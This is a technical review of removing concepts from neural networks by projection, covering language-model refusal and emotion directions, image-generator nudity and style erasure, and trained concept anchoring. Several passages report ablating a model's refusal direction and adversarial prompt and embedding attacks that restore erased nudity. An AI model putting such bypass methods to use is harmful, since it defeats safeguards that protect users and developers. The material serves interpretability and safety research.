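Suppose ordinary states average (10, 0) and the learned direction for a cheerful tone is c = (0.6, 0.8). The average state has a component of 6 along c even though ordinary text is not especially cheerful, so projecting out c moves the average to (6.4, −4.8). Later layers then receive values that may never have occurred in training.

If cheerful states average (13, 4), which is 5 further along c, projection moves their average to (6.4, −4.8) as well. The two averages now coincide, so linear classifiers can no longer detect the concept, but the shared average is far from where either group started. LEACE avoids this shift by subtracting the mean first.

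Marshall and colleagues saw this damage in an RWKV model, a recurrent language model that reads text one token at a time into a running memory. Projecting out a direction at one layer near the middle made the model output a jumble of numbers and word fragments. When they measured the component relative to the average of ordinary states instead, the model wrote coherent text. They illustrate this with a single prompt, and plain projection had not been too strong an edit for Llama 2. The same shift away from the average state may have broken Llama in the test by Haider and colleagues.

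### Two repairs

The first repair measures the component from the ordinary mean m:

h′ = h − (c·(h − m))c.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, propose changing the direction instead. They subtract from c its component along m̂, the unit vector along m, then rescale the remainder to length 1 and project it out from the origin as usual. In the example, the remainder is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), so the corrected direction is (0, 1).

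| State | Plain projection | Measured from the mean | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average (10, 0) | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Ordinary, longer (15, 0) | (9.6, −7.2) | (13.2, −2.4) | (15, 0) |
| Cheerful, average (13, 4) | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (13, 0) |

Neither repair changes the average ordinary state. They differ on the state (15, 0), which points the same way as the average but is 50% longer. Measured from the mean, this state has a component of 3 along c, which the first repair subtracts. The second repair uses the corrected direction, which is perpendicular to the average state, so it doesn't change states that differ from the average only in length.

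However, projecting out the corrected direction removes less of the concept. The difference between cheerful and ordinary states is (3, 4), and projecting out (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). In general, the second repair shrinks the difference to ω times its original length, where the overlap ω is the absolute cosine between c and the average state. A linear classifier can still detect the concept from what remains. Hiding a concept therefore needs the first repair, but the second may be better for changing a model's behaviour with little effect on other text.

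How much the choice of repair matters depends partly on how much states vary in length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured this variation at the last token of prompts in seven models. Lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models and varied much more at most layers of Gemma. In every model, lengths varied least after the last block, so the repairs may differ more at earlier layers.

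### Projection after the last block

Dang and Ngo derive exactly what projection does to a model's choice of words when it comes after the last block. At that point the model only has to turn the state h, with d coordinates, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It rescales the state to a standard length, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and applies a matrix with one row per token. With the gains and the matrix combined into A, the scores are

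ℓ(h) = √d · Ah / |h|.

Let θ be the angle between h and c, so that c·h = |h| cos θ. Projecting out c changes Ah to Ah − |h| cos θ · Ac. It also shortens the state from |h| to |h| sin θ, by Pythagoras. Putting both into the formula gives

ℓ(h′) = (ℓ(h) − cos θ · b) / sin θ, where b = √d · Ac.

The list b contains one number per token and does not depend on the text, so projection always subtracts the same list from the scores, scaled by the cosine between the state and the direction. Dividing by sin θ scales up all the scores by the same factor, so the same token still scores highest. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, this scaling makes likely tokens even more likely. The derivation works for any direction, and the formula fails only when h lies exactly along c, because projection then leaves nothing.

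To see the effect on tone, suppose b is 5 for "delighted", 0 for "pleased" and −5 for an unrelated word fragment. If the three score 8, 6 and 1 in a cheerful sentence and the cosine is 0.6, subtracting 0.6 × b changes the scores to 5, 6 and 4, so the model writes "pleased" instead of "delighted".

In a neutral sentence, the cosine between the model's state and the concept direction should be near zero. If overlap with the average state raises it to 0.4, the edit lowers the score of "delighted" by 2 and raises the fragment's score by 2, whatever the sentence is about. When the spread of these changes, cos θ · b, across the vocabulary exceeds the spread of the model's own scores, the model picks the same few tokens at every step and the text becomes repetitive.

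The average cosine between ordinary states and the concept direction equals the overlap ω times the average cosine between those states and their mean direction. Dang and Ngo describe this average cosine with the mean direction as close to 1. Their measurements imply about 0.93 for Gemma 2 9B but about 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B, so ordinary states cluster less tightly around their mean direction in the Llama model.

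Dang and Ngo checked the formula by using it to predict the first token of each answer, then comparing that prediction with the edited model's output. The two agreed on 96.1% of prompts overall and on 82.1% in the larger Gemma model, whereas an exact identity should give 100%. Numerical differences may explain some of the mismatches, because Dang and Ngo saved the states with one program and generated text with another. Their explanation for Gemma concerns what the model writes later in its answers, which cannot account for a wrong first token.

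The identity holds only at the last layer, because a state edited there goes straight to the word scores. After an edit at an earlier layer, attention and feed-forward blocks process the changed state nonlinearly, and no comparable formula exists.

### Damage measured on eight models

Dang and Ngo tested eight instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their main experiments used a refusal direction, but they also measured how the edits changed answers to 100 everyday instructions. They counted an answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50% similar to the unedited model's answer. The table gives the percentage of answers rewritten.

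| Model | Overlap | Plain projection | Measured from the mean | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 59 | 61 | 60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.03 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04 | 35 | 41 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.13 | 68 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.32 | 88 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 46 | 73 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 44 | 72 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 73 | 72 | 33 |

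Correcting the direction kept more answers from being rewritten when the overlap was larger (rank correlation 0.98). It made little difference where the overlap was small, but in Llama 3.2 3B, where the overlap was large, it reduced the share of answers rewritten from 44% to 26%.

The overlap predicts total damage much less well. Its rank correlation with the rewriting rate under plain projection is only 0.38 in this table. Some models change their wording after any small disturbance, which is probably why projecting out even the corrected direction rewrote 60% of the smallest Qwen model's answers. Dang and Ngo don't report a rewriting rate for a random direction, which would have shown how much of the rewriting any such edit would cause.

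All four models with a small overlap are Qwen models, so differences between model families could also produce the pattern. A second experiment makes that less likely. Dang and Ngo learned directions for four emotions from short stories and calculated how often removing each one would change the most likely next token in stories about the other three. In all eight models, the more an emotion's direction overlapped the average state, the more the correction reduced these changes. Qwen2.5 3B, which had little overlap for refusal, had an overlap of 0.33 for happiness. Correcting its happiness direction reduced the share of changed tokens in the other stories from 37% to 13%.

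Measuring from the mean did badly on the two Llama models, rewriting far more answers than plain projection did. Part of the reason is that Dang and Ngo calculated the ordinary mean at the last token of the prompt, then used it for every token of the answer, where the average state is different. In Llama 3.1 8B, recalculating the mean on generated text raised their score for the edit's strength on the target relative to ordinary text from 3.2 to 14.8. The corrected direction scored 28.3. They do not report how many answers the recalculated version rewrites, so the table probably understates how well measuring from the mean can work.

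A rewritten answer can be as good as the original. A language model that compared edited with unedited answers had no strong overall preference in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and edit. The exception was Gemma 2 9B with the component measured from the mean, where the judging model rated 28% of the edited answers worse and 4.5% better. Scores on MMLU changed by at most 0.7 points under any of the edits, even in the model that rewrote 88% of its answers. A multiple-choice test with four options is evidently too coarse to detect this kind of damage.

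Text collapse was rarer but more serious. Dang and Ngo counted an output as collapsed if a standard compression program could shrink it to less than a fifth of its length, which happens only with very repetitive text. Under plain projection, 50% of Gemma 2 9B's outputs collapsed. Using the corrected direction reduced this to 1%, as did measuring from the mean. The requests were chosen to test refusal, so the 50% figure does not measure how often ordinary text collapses.

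Dang and Ngo propose predicting collapse by dividing the spread of the shift by the spread of the model's own scores. The ratio was 1.03 for Gemma 2 9B and at most 0.90 in every other case, where collapse was rare. But when they subtracted only three quarters of the component in Gemma 2 9B, the ratio fell to about 0.77 and 20% of outputs still collapsed. Gemma 2 2B had a higher ratio, 0.90, but only 1% of its outputs collapsed, so no single threshold fits both models.

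### Behaviour decided at a few tokens and tone spread over a text

In the last-layer formula, removing a direction changes the choice of token only through cos θ · b. If the states behind a behaviour have small cosines with every direction whose removal barely affects ordinary states, removing any one of those directions at that layer can't change the behaviour much. Subtracting two or three times the component strengthens the edit, but multiplies any change to ordinary text by the same factor.

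Refusal is relatively easy to influence in this way because the first few words of an answer largely determine whether the model refuses. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the state and the corrected direction was 0.27 at the first token and about 0.1 afterwards, so the edit was strongest at the start of the answer.

Tone depends on many small choices throughout a text. Removing an emotion's corrected direction changed the most likely next token at only 5% to 15% of positions in that emotion's stories, far less than for refusal. Dang and Ngo also had three of the models generate new stories with each emotion's direction removed. Emotional vocabulary fell by 17% on average, but the share of stories that a judging model assigned to the intended emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The judging model was right on only 66% of a labelled sample, so changes that small are hard to measure.

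Subtracting three times the component along the corrected direction removed 60% of the emotional words for happiness, sadness and fear. The judged emotion fell by only 19 points, so a story can evidently stay sad after losing most of its sad words. The edit also rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated instructions.

A learned direction can capture something narrower than the concept, as happened with anger. Characters in the angry stories often shouted, and the direction mainly raised the scores of closing quotation marks after question and exclamation marks. Removing the direction eliminated the dialogue, but the narration expressed the anger instead, and the judge found the stories about as angry as before.

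### Zeroing a neuron with a large mean

Coordinate ablation has the same problem, because zeroing a coordinate projects out that coordinate's axis relative to the origin. In the two-coordinate example, zeroing the first coordinate changes the average ordinary state from (10, 0) to (0, 0). If the coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the edit moves it ten standard deviations from its usual value on nearly every input, whether or not the concept is present.

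The first repair, applied to a single neuron, sets its activation to the mean, which leaves the average state unchanged. The second repair has no real equivalent for neurons, because subtracting the mean's direction from a neuron's axis usually produces a mixture of several neurons.

The average state can also be concentrated in a few coordinates. After the last block of Gemma 2 9B, ten of the 3,584 coordinates account for 88% of the average state's squared length. Zeroing those ten would shrink the average state to about a third of its length. The top ten account for 35% in Qwen2.5 7B and only 13% in Llama 3.1 8B.

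Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared replacing activations with zero and replacing them with their mean in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, they ablated the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and measured how much accuracy the model lost at telling the two apart. Across the patterns, the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the five models whose average activations were near zero. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, whose averages were often well away from zero.

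The study's description suggests, however, that the replacement value was one average over all coordinates and layers, not each coordinate's own mean. A shared average can be unusual for a particular coordinate, which may be why replacing random coordinates with it lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, while zeroing them lowered it by 1.7. The results show that the replacement value matters more when the average is far from zero, but they don't show which value is less disruptive. Zero was less disruptive in the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied.

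## Removing concepts from image generators while protecting others

Dang and Ngo's corrected direction is perpendicular to the average state, so projecting it out leaves that average unchanged. The same correction can also protect other concepts. In 2026 several teams applied it to image generators, whose owners may want to remove nudity without spoiling pictures of people, or remove one artist's style without losing similar styles.

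These generators turn a written prompt into a picture. A text encoder, a small transformer, computes a hidden state for each token of the prompt. Another network starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. Its cross-attention layers bring in the prompt by turning each token's state into a value vector and adding a weighted mix of these vectors to the developing image. Researchers can remove a concept from the hidden states, the value vectors or the weights that compute those vectors. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older generator that remains the usual test case.

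### Protecting a subspace

Let the columns of R be orthonormal directions that span the concepts to keep, and let c be the direction of the unwanted concept. Subtracting the part of c that lies in the retained subspace gives

c⊥ = c − RRᵀc,

which is perpendicular to every column of R. Now move the state along c⊥ by any amount a, so that h′ = h − ac⊥. Its components along the retained directions are

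Rᵀh′ = Rᵀh − aRᵀc⊥ = Rᵀh,

the same as before. If the edit is a projection, a is proportional to c⊥·h. That is zero for any vector inside the retained subspace, so the projection leaves every such vector completely unchanged.

Protecting the retained subspace also preserves RRᵀc, the part of the unwanted concept c that lies inside it. As with the corrected direction, a cosine of 0.8 with a single retained direction leaves 80% of the length of c. If c lies entirely inside the retained subspace, none of it can be removed. This becomes more likely as more concepts are protected, because a state with 768 coordinates can have only 768 independent directions.

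### How OrthoEraser works

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, combine this protection with the suppression of SAE units. They train a sparse autoencoder on layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the attention between sensitive words and the nouns they describe stood out most. It rewrites 768 coordinates as 3,072 units. Each unit i has a direction wᵢ, and its activity zᵢ is the amount of that direction in the state. The method then works as follows:

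1. For each unit, multiply how often it is active by its average activity, on sensitive prompts and on harmless ones. The units with the largest difference are the unwanted units.
2. Subtract zᵢwᵢ for every unwanted unit, run the autoencoder on the result, and measure how much the activity of each other unit has changed. The benign units that change most are the coupled units.
3. Orthonormalise the directions of the coupled units to obtain R.
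4. For each new prompt, add up zᵢwᵢ over the unwanted units to get d, and compute d⊥ = d − RRᵀd.
5. Subtract λd⊥ from the state, with λ = 3.

Removing an unwanted concept can weaken a benign one because superposition makes their directions overlap. If an unwanted unit has direction (0.8, 0.6) and activity 5, subtracting its contribution removes 4 along the first axis. A benign unit whose activity is measured along that axis then loses activity, even though the prompt still contains its concept.

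OrthoEraser applies the projection to the edit, whereas the methods in earlier sections apply it to the state, so OrthoEraser doesn't set any component of the state to zero. It also does nothing when the unwanted units are inactive, which protects many ordinary prompts whether or not the edit is projected.

### The comparison with plain suppression

Shi and colleagues generated images from prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content and used a detection program to count exposed body parts. They measured damage with two scores on images generated from ordinary captions. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption, so higher is better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the overall statistics of two collections of images differ, so lower is better.

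| Edit | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Suppress the unwanted units | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Suppress only the coupled units | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

Suppressing the coupled units removed little nudity and damaged ordinary images, which supports the choice of units to protect. Suppressing random units reduced nudity detections from 646 to 598, while amplifying the unwanted units raised them to 691. More than half of the original detections were of feet, bellies and armpits, so the count measures bare skin more than explicit content.

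The gap between plain suppression and OrthoEraser is harder to interpret. All three figures for plain suppression are identical to those Shi and colleagues give for SNCE, an earlier method that suppresses one or a few neurons, so the table seems to compare two complete methods rather than one edit with and without protection. Protection can't explain why detections fell from 17 to 5, because at the same strength a protected edit removes less of the unwanted concept. The choice of layer could explain it, since applying OrthoEraser at layer 9 left 17 detections.

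The FID of 1.15 is probably not comparable with the others. Shi and colleagues describe it as the distance from the unedited model's images, so an unedited copy would score about zero. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) reports an FID of 14.23 for the same unedited model, so figures near 16 look like distances from real photographs. The CLIP scores are a safer comparison. They fell by 0.01 with OrthoEraser and 0.47 with plain suppression.

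OrthoEraser's developers ran all of these tests. They also tried it on three other generators, where detections fell by 76 to 213 and CLIP scores fell by at most 0.03. On prompts for violent images, OrthoEraser lowered the share of violent results from 40.1% to 15.6%. RECE, an older method that edits weights, did slightly better, at 14.2%.

### Setting one score to zero and keeping the rest

A related formula removes one concept's score completely while keeping the scores of all the other concepts on a list. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses it on image classifiers to find which sets of concepts a decision depends on. The concept directions come from written descriptions, so the method needs no labelled images.

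Put the directions of all the listed concepts, each of length 1, side by side in a matrix C. Cᵀh then lists the state's scores, meaning its dot products with the concept directions. Let t be the same list with a zero in place of the unwanted concept's score. The edit is

h′ = h − CG⁺(Cᵀh − t), where G = CᵀC.

G contains the dot products between the concepts, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Multiplying both sides by Cᵀ gives

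Cᵀh′ = Cᵀh − GG⁺(Cᵀh − t).

If no listed direction is a linear combination of the others, the new scores are exactly t because GG⁺ is the identity matrix. If the unwanted direction is a linear combination of the others, its score generally can't change while theirs stay fixed, so the formula gives a compromise.

When the concepts are orthogonal, G is the identity. The only nonzero entry of Cᵀh − t is the unwanted score c·h, so the formula reduces to h′ = h − (c·h)c, which is ordinary projection. When the concepts overlap but are independent, it becomes

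h′ = h − (c·h)c⊥ / |c⊥|²,

where c⊥ is the part of c perpendicular to all the other listed concepts. This is an oblique projection, which measures the state along c but moves it along c⊥. Dividing by |c⊥|² makes the movement large enough to bring the score to zero.

This example uses the earlier state (3, 1, 2, 2) and direction c = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), and assumes that (1, 0, 0, 0) represents a concept to keep. Then c⊥ is (0, 0.6, 0, 0). The OrthoEraser rows also assume that the unwanted units contribute 3c.

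| Edit | Result | Unwanted score | Kept score | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Project out c | (0.6, −0.8, 2, 2) | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Project out c⊥ | (3, 0, 2, 2) | 2.4 | 3 | 1 |
| OrthoEraser, λ = 1 | (3, −0.8, 2, 2) | 1.92 | 3 | 1.8 |
| OrthoEraser, λ = 3 | (3, −4.4, 2, 2) | −0.24 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Set the unwanted score to zero | (3, −4, 2, 2) | 0 | 3 | 5 |

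In the last row, the protected first coordinate still contributes 2.4 to the unwanted score. The formula cancels this by making the second coordinate contribute −2.4. A later layer that reads only one of the two coordinates therefore still receives a signal. The more the unwanted concept overlaps with the kept one, the further the state has to move. At a cosine of 0.99 between them, the change would have a length of about 21 instead of 5.

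The table also suggests why OrthoEraser needs a λ above 1. The unwanted score reaches zero when λ = 1/|c⊥|², which is about 2.8 in the example. Shi and colleagues found that values below 3 left harmful content and larger values distorted the image.

An edit can preserve a concept's score but still change its relative strength. The last edit keeps the state's dot product with the protected concept at 3 but lengthens the state from 4.2 to 5.7, so their cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.52. Canizales and colleagues define a concept's strength as this cosine and acknowledge that erasing one concept may change the strengths of others.

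### Partial protection

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) proposes CARE, a method that can protect other concepts to any degree between none and complete. Too little protection may damage too many of them, but complete protection may keep too much of the unwanted concept. CARE edits value vectors while the generator runs. It protects a few concepts, usually six, by protecting each direction in proportion to how strongly their value vectors extend along it.

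If t is the unwanted concept's value vector and the rows of B are the vectors of the M concepts to keep, CARE projects out the direction

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t.

Suppose t has equal components along two axes. The kept vectors have an average squared component of 0.8 along the first axis and none along the second. With γ = 0.2, the formula divides the first component of t by 1 and the second by 0.2, so the first axis gets only a fifth of the weight of the second. A very large γ makes the weights equal, as in plain projection, while a very small γ approaches complete protection of the kept vectors.

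Upman and colleagues compared CARE with AdaVD, a 2025 method that projects out t itself. They measured removal by the CLIP score for the erased name, and damage by the FID of images of other subjects. Lower is better for both. CARE did better on both measures when erasing the actor Bruce Lee. His CLIP score fell from 30.8 to 18.4 with CARE and to 20.7 with AdaVD, while the FID for images of Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD.

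When erasing Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE removed Mickey less completely than AdaVD did, with a score of 22.6 compared with 19.9, but it did less damage to the four other subjects. With γ at 0.1 or below, protection blocked the removal of Bruce Lee almost completely, and his score stayed near 30. Protecting identities too similar to his also weakened the removal, with a score of 22.9 compared with 17.2 for the usual protected set.

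### Building the protection into the weights

OrthoEraser and CARE change activations each time the generator runs and leave its weights alone. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, change the weights once. Let W be a matrix that cross-attention applies to a token's vector, c the vector for the unwanted concept and s the vector for a substitute, such as "temple" for "church". For one unwanted concept, their new matrix is

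W′ = W + W(s − c)c⊥ᵀ / |c⊥|²,

where c⊥ is the part of c outside the protected subspace. For a protected vector p, c⊥ᵀp is zero, so W′p = Wp. For the unwanted concept, c⊥ᵀc equals |c⊥|², so W′c = Ws and the generator treats "church" as "temple". The division by |c⊥|² plays the same role as in the score formula, and again a large overlap requires a large edit.

The other projection in the method's name is optional. It projects c onto the span of several safe concepts to get the substitute, which usually makes the weight change smaller. The main tests with objects used a single substitute instead.

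Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check what the model still generated. Before any edit, the classifier recognised the requested object in 85.9% of images. The table gives averages over the ten erasures.

| Method | Erased object still recognised | Loss on the other nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| Double projection | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
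| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7% | 32.5 points |

UCE also has a formula for the new weights, but it minimises the total error over erased and preserved concepts, so it may worsen one to improve the other. ConceptPrune removes neurons associated with the concept, and comparing it with double projection is the closest these studies come to testing neuron removal against projection. ConceptPrune erased less completely and did far more damage. For five artists' styles, the loss on other styles was 16.7 points with ConceptPrune and 0.5 with double projection. However, double projection also redirects the prompt to a substitute and explicitly protects other concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing neurons rather than projecting out a direction.

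Algebraically, protected concepts should lose nothing, but other objects lost 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the matrix never receives a concept's vector in pure form, because the text encoder adds information about the word's position and mixes in information from neighbouring words. In FLUX, a newer generator, they edited the embedding layers, which come before this mixing, and the average loss was 0.6 points.

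### When an activation edit can become a weight edit

Saha and colleagues apply the same projection to the value vectors for every prompt. They can therefore build it into the matrix that computes those vectors, as in language models, instead of editing activations.

OrthoEraser and CARE can't be built into the weights in this way. The size of OrthoEraser's edit depends on which SAE units are active. CARE, like AdaVD, has a gate that turns the edit on when a token's value vector resembles the unwanted concept's. These conditional edits hardly affect prompts that don't trigger them, but they need extra code whenever the generator runs, and anyone with access to the program can remove that code. A weight edit applies to every prompt and stays in any copy of the model file.

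### How often the concept came back

An image generator may stop producing an erased concept when users ask for it directly but still produce it in response to adversarial prompts, which people or programs find by searching for prompts that bring the concept back. OrthoEraser reduced the success rate of one set of these prompts, Ring-A-Bell, from 83.1% to 2.7%, and that of another set, P4D, from 98.7% to 34.6%. About a third of the P4D prompts still worked, although the ordinary test had found only five exposed body parts. SNCE did somewhat worse, at 6.3% and 42.6%.

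Saha and colleagues found a larger gap for plain projection. The table shows how often, in percent, the generator produced nudity. Two of the attacks search for prompts, while the embedding attack searches over the numbers that represent a prompt, so it isn't limited to real words.

| Method | Direct request | Embedding attack | Prompt attack | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 85 | 82 | 90 | 14.2 |
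| AdaVD | 2 | 86 | 72 | 70 | 15.5 |
| STEREO | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 16.7 |
| PARSE | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 14.2 |

AdaVD nearly eliminated nudity on direct requests but provided almost no protection against the embedding attack. It removes only the recorded direction, and its gate may not open when an input produces the concept through a different direction. Results for objects were similar. After AdaVD erased garbage trucks, direct requests never produced one, but the embedding attack succeeded 95% of the time. STEREO, which searches for adversarial inputs and trains against them, blocked most attacks but did more damage to ordinary images.

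Saha and colleagues' method, PARSE, ranks the text encoder's vocabulary by how similarly each entry and the unwanted concept steer the image. The closest entries, after a check on sample images, form the set to erase, and the rest form the set to keep. PARSE makes the directions to erase orthogonal to those to keep, then projects out the resulting directions.

PARSE then searches for an input that still brings the concept back. If more than 60% of the length of that input's value vector lies outside both the kept and the erased subspaces, it adds the outside part to the directions it removes. It repeats the search up to five times.

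Projecting out more directions makes removal more robust because a generator can often produce a concept in several ways. If either of two directions, c₁ or c₂, is enough to produce nudity, projecting out only c₁ still lets inputs produce it through c₂. Projecting out the plane that contains both directions prevents this. But a larger subspace also contains more of other concepts, especially related ones, so removing it damages them more. Requiring the new directions to be orthogonal to the kept concepts limits this damage, though it also leaves in place any directions in the protected subspace that can produce the unwanted concept.

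Saha and colleagues tested expansion and protection separately. These are their results for nudity:

| Version of PARSE | Embedding attack succeeds | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither expansion nor protection | 22% | 15.15 | 30.80 |
| Expansion only | 4.2% | 15.20 | 30.70 |
| Protection only | 24% | 14.70 | 31.05 |
| Both | 3.4% | 14.24 | 31.30 |

Expansion accounts for nearly all the gain in robustness, but without protection it did slightly more damage to ordinary images. Protection alone improved ordinary images and made the attack slightly more successful, as expected from the geometry. These differences are small, and expansion sometimes lowered the FID. It did so without protection for Van Gogh's style, and when added to protection for nudity, where the FID fell from 14.70 to 14.24. Removing more directions shouldn't improve ordinary images, so some of the variation is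 probably noise.

PARSE's search for remaining routes also resembles the embedding attack in the test, since both optimise the numbers that represent a prompt. Ring-A-Bell works differently, so PARSE's low rate on it is better evidence that the removal will hold against attacks that differ from its search. The main experiments on CARE and double projection include no adversarial prompts, so both methods may share AdaVD's weakness despite their good results on ordinary requests.

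The number of concepts an edit can protect is limited. PARSE keeps about 40,000 vocabulary entries on average, far more than a value vector has coordinates. Protecting them all exactly would probably fill the whole space and leave nothing to remove, so in practice the protected subspace must cover only their main directions. Zhang and colleagues explicitly keep only the strongest directions of the protected set, and they prove a limit on how much the remaining directions can change. Shi and colleagues expect the same difficulty if OrthoEraser has to remove hundreds of concepts at once, because the growing protected set could shrink the edit almost to zero.

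## Training a model to keep a concept on known coordinates

The image-generator methods work around overlaps that formed between concepts during training. Another approach prevents the overlap by training the network to keep a concept on a coordinate chosen in advance. The concept direction c is then a coordinate axis, so projecting out c and ablating the coordinate are the same edit, and the experimenter doesn't have to estimate c from examples.

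*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tested this idea on small autoencoders, networks that turn an input into a hidden state and then rebuild the input from it.

### Anchoring red to the first coordinate

The inputs were colours, each described by three numbers from 0 to 1 for red, green and blue. An encoder with one or two small hidden layers turned each colour into a state z with four or five coordinates, rescaled to length 1. A decoder turned z back into a colour. Training minimised a weighted sum of three terms:

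- The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the input colour and the output colour.
- The separation term is the average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes almost nothing, so the term pushes apart only states that nearly coincide.
- The anchor term, 1 − c·z, applies only to colours labelled red. It is zero when z lies exactly on the first axis.

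For a concept that needs several coordinates, the sum of the squares of all the other coordinates replaces the anchor term. Fraser and Wielopolski used this version in some models to move vivid colours into the plane of the first two coordinates, where they formed a colour wheel.

On average, only 83 of 96,064 training examples (0.09%) carried the label "red". The labels were also unreliable, since pure red received the label only 8% of the time. But the examples all came from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour appeared nearly 200 times. The labelling formula implies that about 30 colours, or 6% of the grid, received the label at least once. A dataset that rarely repeats an example might therefore need a larger share of labels.

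The method also needed hand-tuning. Fraser and Wielopolski changed the weights of the terms during training and found no fixed weights that worked well.

### Three ways to remove red

Suppression removes the component of z along c while the network runs, and it can be switched off. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the encoder weights and bias that write coordinate 1, and the decoder weights that read it. Pruning deletes the coordinate from the network, which has the same effect on the output as weight ablation.

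The table shows how much each edit raised the mean squared error, which was 0.00 for every listed colour before the edits. Replacing red with middle grey would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give 0.33 on average.

| Colour | Anchor only, suppression | Anchor only, weight ablation | Anchor and repulsion, suppression | Anchor and repulsion, weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
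| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor term alone, weight ablation destroyed cyan along with red. The network had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of the same axis. Suppression left cyan intact, probably because its strength, as defined in the paper's appendix, depends on max(0, c·z), which is zero for states on the negative side. A plain projection would have removed cyan's component along that axis too. When Fraser and Wielopolski projected out both colour-wheel coordinates in another model, without this limit, cyan's error rose by 0.26.

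The two edits also act at different points, suppression after the state is rescaled to length 1 and weight ablation before. Weight ablation turns an unscaled state of (−3, 0.3, 0.4, 0) into (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0), which rescaling stretches to (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). This full-length state may represent an unrelated colour. Zeroing the same coordinate after rescaling leaves about (0, 0.1, 0.13, 0), which is much shorter. So projection and coordinate ablation give the same result only if they act at the same point in the network and treat both signs alike.

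To protect cyan, Fraser and Wielopolski added two repulsion terms for every colour. One penalised the square of coordinate 1, and the other penalised any component along −c. Early in training, repulsion dominated to clear the coordinate, and then the anchor term pulled red into it. Afterwards, weight ablation removed red and left cyan unharmed.

Error also increased for colours similar to red. It grew with the square of a colour's similarity to red after suppression, and with the cube after weight ablation. A colour half as similar to red as red itself would therefore have about a quarter of red's error after suppression and about an eighth after weight ablation.

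For each design, the table reports the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs. Across all runs, the fit between similarity and error (R², where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.95 for suppression, with little variation, and 0.86 for weight ablation with repulsion, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Permanent removal was therefore less dependable.

### The imprint of a deleted concept

Fraser and Wielopolski think the concept of red leaves a lasting imprint on how the remaining coordinates represent other colours, so someone might still detect after pruning that the network once represented it. They also point out that inputs containing the removed concept may produce unusually small states before rescaling. In the example above, removing coordinate 1 shortens the unscaled state from 3.04 to 0.5.

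They did not test either expectation. One test would be to train a new decoder on the remaining coordinates and see how much red it recovers. Another would be to compare the pruned network with networks trained without red.

### From colours to language

Colours are an easy case because the network can represent them without superposition. Three numbers describe any colour, while a five-coordinate state of fixed length can vary in four independent ways, so reserving a coordinate for red still leaves three. Language models have to store far more concepts, with less definite boundaries. Fraser and Wielopolski also note that a transformer might carry an anchored concept past the constrained layer through the residual stream, and that anchoring many concepts could make training harder.

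Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues had already shown in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that training can place a concept on a chosen coordinate in a language model. Their method controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and, wherever the next word was "California", blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 through every residual-stream coordinate except the first. Only weights that wrote to the first coordinate in those layers could learn from these examples.

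Although only "California" was routed to the first axis, the words whose output vectors lay closest to it included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Adding to this one coordinate made the model write about California. Cloud and colleagues call the spread to related words absorption, and suggest that once a network has learned a useful feature in one place, it is less likely to learn it elsewhere. Absorption could make incomplete labels sufficient, but deleting the coordinate may then remove more than the labelled concept.

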